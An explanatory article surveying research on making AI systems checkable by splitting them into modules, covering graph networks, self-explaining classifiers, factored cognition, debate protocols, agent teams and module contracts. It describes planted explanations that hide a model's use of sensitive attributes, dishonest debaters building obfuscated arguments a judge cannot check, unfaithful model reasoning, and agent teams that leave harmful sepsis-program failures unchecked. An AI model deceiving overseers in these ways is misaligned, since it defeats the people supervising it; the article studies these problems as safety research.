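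| Nodes in graph | Earlier design, nodes correct | Earlier design, whole graphs correct | Discrete design, whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

The earlier network had a small error rate per node, but large graphs have so many nodes that it made at least one error in nearly all of them. The discrete design made no errors on this task or on five others, including finding shortest paths.

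The network differs from an ordinary graph network in three ways. After every step, it rounds the internal values of each node and edge to one of a fixed set of states, such as "reached" or "not reached". Each node accepts a message from exactly one neighbor instead of blending messages from all of them. The network also keeps quantities such as road lengths separate from these states. It can add them, copy them, or use them to choose between neighbors that are otherwise equally good, but it can't use them in its other calculations.

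These limits make a proof possible. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and there are finitely many of each. A person can therefore list every combination and check that the network makes the same change as the original algorithm. The rule for choosing a neighbor also has finitely many cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks this way and concluded that they will follow the algorithm correctly on a graph of any size. The method avoids the large amount of work that proofs about neural networks generally require. Like the 100-case proof for the digit adder, it works because there are finitely many cases to check.

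The networks needed detailed supervision to achieve this. During training, they received the number of steps to run and the correct state of every node and edge after each step, called hints. Without hints, the researchers tried only breadth-first search, and no network reached a perfect score on the validation graphs. The best ones used their states to number the nodes by distance from the start, which with k states works only up to a distance of about k. Because the states were discrete, the researchers could at least see what had gone wrong.

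Anyone who can supply hints already has a correct algorithm and could run it. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) therefore treats textbook algorithms as controlled test cases rather than as programs that need replacing. According to the paper, researchers still don't know in general when a learned algorithm is certain to work beyond its training data. The long-term hope is to use such networks on messy real-world data, where no exact program can run, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave this to future work. A proof about the state changes would not cover a separate network that turned that data into states.

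Recent results also show that checking a network depends heavily on making its states discrete. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes training a neural controller, extracting a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and verifying that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The certificate covers the extracted model, and extending it to the neural network requires further assumptions. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tested a graph transformer on graphs with added material that provably could not affect the correct answer. The network still changed some of its answers. Training it to ignore such additions reduced these errors, but also made it respond less to additions that should have changed the answer.

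### When a network highlights its own evidence

Many graphs have no known law or algorithm behind them. A chemist may want to predict whether a molecule causes mutations and see which atoms led to the prediction. Self-explaining graph networks try to provide this with two modules. An extractor e selects part of the graph G, and a classifier g computes the answer from that part alone:

answer = g(e(G))

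The selected part is the explanation. It seems to have to be relevant, because the classifier has nothing else to work with.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how this reasoning fails. In its example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet. The task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "yes" and green means "no". Every answer is correct, yet the explanation never includes a red or blue node. The extractor's choice of node carries the information, so cutting the classifier off from the rest of the graph doesn't help.

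Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can achieve the lowest possible error with explanations of this sort. A dishonest developer could use this weakness to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. When the researchers trained three designs to highlight irrelevant nodes, the models usually did so while staying about as accurate as before.

Standard tests of faithfulness can miss the problem. One test deletes everything except the explanation and checks whether the answer stays the same. If only the green node is left, there are no red or blue nodes to count, so the extractor highlights green again and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues' test keeps the explanation, tries deleting many different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any deletion changes the answer. It rejected 94% to 100% of the planted explanations on two datasets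 but about 50% to 60% on the other two. It can also reject a good explanation if the altered graphs are too unusual for the model, and it can't detect irrelevant parts added to a genuine explanation.

The failures also occur without dishonesty. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues had already found that the designs they tested did not guarantee faithful explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs normally, with settings that favor short explanations. Some of their graphs came from images of digits divided into patches, and others came from sentences with one comma and one period each.

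| Data | Design | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | Typically highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | The background |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

No design was reliable on both kinds of data. SMGNN highlighted sensible words in sentences but the background in images, and GSAT passed the test on sentences only by highlighting everything. These networks apply to many more problems than force laws or textbook algorithms, because a program can turn almost any image or text into a graph. But even an accurate highlight shows only where the evidence is, not how the model uses it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out that a network can highlight the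 same part of a graph for two different reasons.

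## Does splitting a task into small questions make the work checkable?

*Factored cognition* divides up the task and leaves the network as it is, whereas concept bottlenecks, experts and graph networks divide up the network. A person or a model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each with limited context, and combines the answers. To answer "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", the person or model answers separate subquestions about how many people played in each band, then compares the two numbers.

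Each call to the model is a module, and the text passed between calls is an interface that anyone can read. If one subanswer is that a band has three members, an auditor can look that up without knowing anything about the network that produced it. But the model itself is as opaque as before, so the auditor can't see how it arrived at "three". The method therefore relies on people being able to judge the small steps, and on the final answer depending on those steps.

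### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested the idea on people because the language models of the time were too weak. Participants first split tasks into pieces and solved them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the lab changed its approach because any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. From March 2019, participants instead split up the job of evaluating somebody else's answer.

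In these experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, but one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest of the same kind, with a different judge.

The trees still grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and never produced an answer. Participants also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began looking into giving each subtask to several people and taking a vote. By October 2019, the lab had not shown that the method worked reliably.

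Ought (2020) tried much smaller trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

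The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. With scoring settings chosen after the fact, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. Since 25 of the 49 claims were false, rejecting all of them would have scored 51%. The method accepted only one false claim, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought reports three other settings, which scored between 55% and 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

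One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence that showed the claim was false was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Limiting the context made the step quick to judge but also removed this evidence, which the judge needed.

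In later work with language models, Ought split the task of assessing the evidence in randomized controlled trials into smaller steps, and built tools for examining and debugging the model's work at each step. In this approach, called iterated decomposition, a developer finds the step that failed, rewrites it or splits it further, and runs the program again.

### Do the steps determine the answer?

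A language model can write out sensible steps and still reach its answer in some other way. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question into smaller ones makes a model's reasoning more faithful (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

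They compared three methods. In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in a single pass. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it also uses a single pass but writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers. In *factored decomposition*, the model lists subquestions, answers each one in a fresh context that leaves out the original question, and updates the list until it has enough information. It then answers the original question in a final call that includes all the subanswers.

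In one test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and recorded how often the final answer changed. In another, they added a misleading cue to the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one pass | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
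| Answer changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a misleading cue | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Most of the improvement in the first test came from the question-and-answer format, since the single-pass version already reached 28.7%. Separate contexts mattered more for the misleading cue, because a call that never receives the cue can't follow it. Decomposition in one pass was more vulnerable to the cue than ordinary chain of thought. Factored decomposition was about four points less accurate than chain of thought.

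Even with factored decomposition, the answer stayed the same in about two thirds of cases after the researchers inserted a mistake. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered. But the final call also receives the original question, so it can answer from its own knowledge and ignore the subanswers that an auditor would read. These figures also come from a 2023 model, and newer models may use their written steps differently.

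### Small errors over many steps

Splitting a task also creates more places for it to fail. If every step has to be right, and each one independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a million steps, it is practically zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, asks a model the same small question repeatedly and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other, and the chance of accepting the right answer is

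1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole task succeeds. For p = 0.999, the results are:

| Required lead, k | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote were right 90% of the time, a lead of eight votes would give a 98% chance of completing a million steps. But the steps have to be small. If each call had to produce a long sequence of moves, correct sequences would still match each other, but they would become rare, and the number of votes needed would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

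The test was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. With a required lead of three, the system made every move correctly.

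The formula assumes that errors are independent, but repeated answers from one model can share a mistake. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong far more often when the researchers included very long or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of the shared errors, although one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

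Voting also lowers accuracy wherever the model favors a wrong answer. If single votes are right 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of success to 23%. Voting removes random errors but not misconceptions. It compares each answer only with other answers from the same model, so agreement is weak evidence against a fault that all the copies share.

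The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call required planning. The position of 20 disks fits in a short prompt, and the only earlier move that matters is the last one. The steps are all alike, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. Answers can be compared for an exact match, so counting votes requires no judgment. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. Such a program could just as easily check each move.

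They think a call with a narrow job and a limited view is safer because people can audit and contain it more easily. This is plausible for a call that moves one disk, but less so for a step like "choose the best treatment", where much more can go wrong inside a single answer. They also say it is an open question how wide a range of important problems people can split this finely. When models do the splitting themselves, early results on multiplying long numbers are promising.

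### Who decides how to split the task?

In most real work, nobody supplies the strategy, so the system must find the subquestions itself. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent, DOLORES, that does this as it works. The agent writes a short Python program for each task. Some lines are ordinary code, some send a small question to a language model, and some pass a harder piece to a new copy of the agent, which splits it again. For a task about volleyball courts in "the City by the Bay", the program might use a model call to identify San Francisco, a new copy of the agent to list the courts, and code to pick the one with the most tie-breaks.

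The researchers tested DOLORES against four existing agent designs, using four benchmarks and three open models. It did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, and its average improvement over the strongest existing design was 24.8%. On a benchmark of long chains of questions about invented people, it scored 0.369 out of 1 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.252 for the best existing design.

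It used 12.9 times as many tokens in total, though each separate thread of reasoning was much shorter. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, the researchers gave the strongest rival on each benchmark a similar budget and let it vote among several complete answers. This changed the rivals' scores by at most 0.024. By contrast, voting on single moves made MAKER's million-step run possible.

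Most of the agent's success depended on examples written by people. For each benchmark, the researchers invented two or three similar tasks, worked out how they would solve them, and turned their solutions into 5 to 10 examples of good splits. Without the examples, scores fell by 70% on average, and from 0.369 to 0.113 on the benchmark of invented people. Replacing the examples with written principles for splitting tasks gave an even lower score there, 0.080. The paper concludes that current models need people to work out how to split a task, and that the agent cannot handle a new field that requires very different splits.

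The models in these tests, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 families, are far weaker than the best current ones, so a stronger model might need fewer examples. An auditor still needs to check the quality of the split, because a model that copies the pattern of an example can produce a tidy list of subquestions that leaves out the important one.

Splitting doesn't suit every task either. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared six methods using GPT-4o mini and found that none was best on every task. The method with the highest average score plans subtasks, some of which can run in parallel, and solves them in separate calls. It scored 64.3 against 49.6 for chain of thought on a task that combined five trivia questions into a story, but 90.8 against 93.5 on school mathematics. It also used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. On harder mathematics problems,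 the paper found that using a larger model for the subtasks helped more than using one for the planning. Good planning may therefore matter most on tasks where the right split is not obvious, like those in the DOLORES tests.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The errors so far have been accidental, but a system might also split a question in a way that hides an error. This matters for *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two AI systems argue about an answer. One breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. For example, a reviewer who suspects a bug in a large program could narrow the dispute to a single line.

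The method assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, but sometimes nobody can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor of x, and no known method can do this in a practical amount of time. If the honest debater picks an interval at random, the claim about it is probably true.

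This is an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that no checker can locate. A debater can build one without number theory. To defend a false statement F, the debater can choose any statement A that nobody can settle, then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Checking a hundred at random would miss the false one about 90% of the time. Obfuscated arguments also appeared in earlier experiments in which people debated physics problems.

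One solution is to make the debaters write out the entire argument, but this gives up the main advantage of splitting, which is that the judge has to check only a small part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the second debater's task. The first debater, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims. The second, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, provided the prover named the right direction.

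In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, and will probably pick an interval that doesn't contain it. The estimator is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point after the next split. The prover gains almost nothing from the false argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

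However, a dishonest estimator could attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the argument that most of them did has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. When exactly one subclaim is always wrong and each is equally likely to be that one, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

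Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that can answer every subquestion can win with a stable argument. They also prove that an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from profiting, even if the argument is unstable. In doubtful cases, the protocol therefore rejects correct arguments instead of accepting false ones. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.

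The proof leaves out much of the work people would want to check. The protocol takes less effort than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split. That rules out chains in which every step must be right, such as the moves in the Towers of Hanoi. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so splits must be small, which limits how far ρ can fall below that number. The result is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that training real models this way would produce honest debaters.

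### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Developers now routinely split large jobs among several agents, each with its own instructions and context. John Wentworth's warning that understanding every part may not be enough applies to these teams too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, and even if the rest are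 discharged, the average cost is $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which one to favor.

A single agent wrote the whole program, while the team's manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results when it works alone, or on one team task, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

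The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Many treated the problem as outside their assigned part. This can be sensible for one agent, since developers usually want agents to stay within their instructions, but it meant that no agent took responsibility for the overall result.

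The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
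|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programming agents, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. The safety document stated the safety goals, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious within their own parts. Using the safety lead and the safety document together was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks. It also worked best when teams running Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients.

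In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each agent's part before the agent could finish it, but this didn't reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

The explanation fits the sepsis task better than the news task, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified these behaviors from the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome but had to support every label with a quotation. All the teams used Anthropic's models, so teams built on other companies' models may fail in different ways or need different remedies.

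## If every module passes its check, does the system pass?

In the sepsis experiment, the agents finished their assigned parts, but the complete program still missed many sick patients. John Wentworth regards failures of this kind as the main obstacle to any plan for making AI safe piece by piece. Engineers partly address the problem with contracts, which state what each module needs from its surroundings and what it delivers. With suitable contracts, checks on the modules combine into a proof about the whole system, provided someone can write down what each module must do.

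### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth uses his own knowledge as the example. His premises are:

1. He understands how a transistor works. A voltage at one terminal lets current flow between two others.
2. He understands the connections too. He can wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code for that processor, write a compiler for a language such as Python, and program and train a neural network in Python.
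3. He does not understand what goes on inside the trained network.

A person can therefore understand every piece of a system, and how the pieces connect, without understanding the system. Wentworth makes the same point about supervision. Someone who watched every logic gate while a malicious program ran would see each gate working properly but do almost nothing to stop the program. He allows one exception, when well-intentioned agents are capable enough to predict how their actions affect the whole organization. He doesn't expect this to help when each agent handles only a small piece, as in factored cognition, since dividing a problem into smaller pieces leaves more of it in combining them.

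Wentworth's example refutes the rule that understanding always composes, but it also contains several steps at which understanding does compose. Chip designers treat a range of high voltages as 1 and a range of low voltages as 0, and they require each gate's output to lie further inside its range than the next gate needs. Small errors then die out, so designers can reason about ones and zeros without following the current through billions of transistors. Programmers in turn rely on the processor's instruction manual, and Python users rely on the definition of the language.

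At each of these levels, somebody wrote a specification of what the level below must deliver. But the weights came from training, and nobody specified what they compute. The argument therefore applies most strongly to modules that have a label but no specification.

### Good interfaces and good engineering

One reader replied to Wentworth that transistors are an extreme case. The reader argued that a system with a single safe part is obviously safe, so the risk must grow with the number of parts and the ways they can interact. The reader expected that a fairly large system could stay safe if good interfaces allowed few unforeseen interactions.

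If every module passes its check, the system plausibly passes too, but this depends on the interfaces between modules, and few of the designs described so far have good ones. A short list of concepts with rounded values is a good interface. Mixture-of-experts layers lack one because each expert can read and change the whole hidden state. Agents divide up their work in ordinary language, which people who are optimistic about splitting tasks tend to consider a good interface, but an objection in the same discussion was that it leaks and loses information.

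A second common reply is that engineers already build large systems they understand. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, described the standard method in 2020 as a "V". On the way down, engineers split a system into subsystems and design each one. On the way up, they test the subsystems, join them, and test the result against the original requirements. The method has worked well where engineers understand the components and how they interact, but they understand both less well when the components are neural networks. Even if a perception system recognizes red lights very accurately, the car may still fail the requirement that it stop at them.

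Some dependable software is not modular. One function in the database program MySQL runs during almost every search, has more than 1,500 lines, and refers to hundreds of variables. About 20 years of revision and use have probably made it reliable, but not easy to understand. Engineering experience therefore supports testing the whole system as well as its parts.

### A contract between a camera and a brake

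A contract is a pair (A, G). A is what the module assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and G is what it guarantees when A holds. The module meets its contract if A ⇒ G is true every time it runs.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), and its brakes take 8 meters per second off its speed every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. Two modules share the job:

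| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The weather is clear | The reported distance is within 2 meters of the true one |
| Brake | The reported distance is within 2 meters of the true one | The car stops at least 3 meters short of the obstacle |

The brake module starts full braking when the reported distance falls to 30 meters, which allows 25 meters for stopping, 3 for the gap and 2 for the camera's error. If the camera reads 2 meters too high, the true distance at that moment is 28 meters, and the car stops 3 meters short. If it reads 2 meters too low, the car stops 7 meters short. (The example ignores delays and supposes that the camera picks up the obstacle in time.)

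The proof for the whole car has three steps. The weather is clear, so the camera's assumption holds. The camera's error is therefore at most 2 meters, which is what the brake module assumes. So the car stops at least 3 meters short. Nobody has to look inside either module, and an engineer who replaces the camera only needs to check the new one against the camera's contract. The drawback is that the car usually brakes earlier than it has to.

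In fog, the proof fails at its first step. If the camera reads 8 meters too high, an obstacle it reports at 30 meters is actually 22 meters away, and the car hits it at about 25 km/h. The system fails even though both modules pass their checks, because the camera's contract doesn't cover fog and the brake module's contract doesn't cover an 8-meter camera error.

The system therefore needs a way to detect when an assumption stops holding. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the module report "unknown" or a degraded status, and that a monitor then hand control to a simpler, verified controller. In the example, the car would slow down in fog. But the fog detector is a new module with its own contract, and if it is a neural network, its developers face the same difficulty.

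*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying and checking what language-model agents do, finds that monitoring during use is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

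### When contracts fit together

The camera and the brake form a simple chain. For networks of many interacting controllers, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) proves that the controllers' contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole network if and only if two conditions hold. Each controller's guarantee must be at least as strong as what its neighbors assume about it, and no group of controllers may form a loop in which each relies on an assumption that the previous one can break.

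When modules' guarantees depend on each other in a circle, the system can fail even though every module meets its contract. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor, and each guarantees to keep left on the assumption that the other does too. If both drift into the middle, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. Engineers can sometimes fix this by having each robot guarantee to keep left for one moment longer than the other has. If both start on the left, keeping left at each moment then ensures that they keep left at the next. According to Kanno and colleagues, nobody has a general method for building controllers that meet this stronger requirement.

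Splitting a system into smaller parts makes each calculation easier but requires larger safety margins. Each part has to allow for everything its neighbors' contracts permit, including behavior that rarely or never occurs, and smaller parts leave more neighbors to allow for. Kanno and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff on a simulated network of tanks with no learned components.

### Contracts with probabilities

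A learned module seldom comes with an absolute guarantee, so its contract has to hold with some probability. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such contracts. It accepts proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions as evidence. Suppose tests show with confidence c₁ that one module meets its contract in at least a share p₁ of runs, and with confidence c₂ that another does so in at least a share p₂. Both then meet their contracts in at least

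p₁ + p₂ − 1

of runs, with confidence c₁c₂, provided that the evidence for each was gathered independently. The error limits add up as they did in the two-digit classifier, so a hundred modules that each meet their contracts in 99% of runs yield a guarantee of 0%.

The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 30 meters and the sensors report 29, 31 and 80, the median is 31. The median is accurate whenever the radar and laser are both accurate, whatever the camera reports.

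This covered 35% of the simulated driving conditions without any testing. Vin and colleagues could then spend all their simulation time on the other 65%, where at least one guarantee lapsed. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55%, at the same confidence, when they tested the system as a whole for eight hours. The modular analysis exceeded that 91.55% within 15 minutes.

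In a second study, a drone had to fly along a wall in the wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. The sensors' guarantees covered 53% of conditions, and the guaranteed success rate rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. Writing the braking proofs by hand took a long time, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them.

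These results are good evidence for the method of combining contracts but provide little evidence about learned modules. Neither study used a neural network for perception. The "learned" camera's output was the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's sensors worked in a similar way. Vin and colleagues assumed the manufacturers' guarantees, and they leave the gap between simulation and the real world to future work. The modular analysis could use those guarantees while the ordinary test could not, so the gain doesn't come only from splitting the system into modules. In the conditions that the proof covers, the design succeeds by outvoting the learned sensor, so the proof doesn't depend on what that sensor does.

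### Why smaller proofs can be much easier

Proving a property of the learned module itself can be hard because there can be too many cases to check. In a common type of network, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its total along unchanged. Once someone fixes which units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so a computer can check that case quickly. But a network with 40 units can have up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 1.1 trillion. Deciding whether any input makes such a network violate a given property is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Practical tools can rule out many cases early, but not always.

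Two 20-unit modules have at most 2²⁰ cases each, or about 2.1 million in total. Splitting the network therefore reduces the worst-case count by a factor of more than 500,000.

The saving depends on a property P that describes what passes between the modules. P must be loose enough that the first module's output always satisfies it, and strict enough that the second module works correctly on any input that satisfies it. A separate proof establishes each condition. Without such a property, the checker has to follow each of the first module's million possible cases through each of the second module's million, which brings the total back to 1.1 trillion.

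Splitting a network also helps only if the modules are very small. A network with a million units has up to 2^1,000,000 cases to check, and each half has up to 2^500,000, which is still too many. Modules of realistic size need some further simplification, such as the small set of discrete states that made the proof about breadth-first search possible.

### The property nobody can write down

"Within 2 meters of the true distance" is a precise property for the brake module, but it is harder to use for the camera module because, as with handwritten digits, no formula gives the right answer from the pixels. A proof about the camera module would need a mathematical model of how roads, light and lenses produce images, and it would hold only where that model is accurate. Vin and colleagues therefore assumed or tested their sensor contracts instead of proving them.

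"Pedestrian" is even harder to define, because no measurement can settle doubtful cases such as someone pushing a bicycle, a person getting out of a parked car, or a reflection in a shop window. An engineer can prove that the car stops whenever the pedestrian signal is on, but can't prove that the signal is on when it should be, because there is no agreed statement of when that is.

Zheng and colleagues respond that a perception module should report more than a label such as "pedestrian". It should also provide the evidence for that judgment, the place and time to which it applies, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions in which the module is reliable. Developers can test some of this, for example by checking whether the module is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% certainty. This gives later modules more information than a yes or no, but it replaces a proof with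 statistics about the situations developers tested. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

Asking a language model to write the specification doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translation of plain language into formal logic usually produces well-formed formulas, but often with the wrong meaning. For example, "stop for pedestrians" could become "whenever the pedestrian signal is on, the speed will eventually be zero". A car that hits a pedestrian and stops an hour later satisfies that formula, so a valid proof that the car meets the specification would give false assurance that it stops for pedestrians.

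A proof depends on a stated property, a model of the system, some assumptions, and a match between that model and the system in use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that this dependence is a strength because it lets people inspect the limits of their understanding. Someone who reads the camera's contract can see that it doesn't cover fog, which a good average test score would not reveal.

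### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all.

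The researchers first worked out how the network works. Its attention stage gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as 47. The network then copies whichever number received the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using these facts in a proof, the researchers can check a much smaller set of inputs, with at most three different values each, and work out a limit for the rest. Shorter proofs rely on more of this explanation of the network.

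| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks inputs with at most three values | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Relies on more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks in all three rows were equally accurate, and only their provable accuracy fell. No explanation covers everything in a network, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Without one technique for limiting the effect of these unexplained parts, provable accuracy in the last row dropped to 34.9%.

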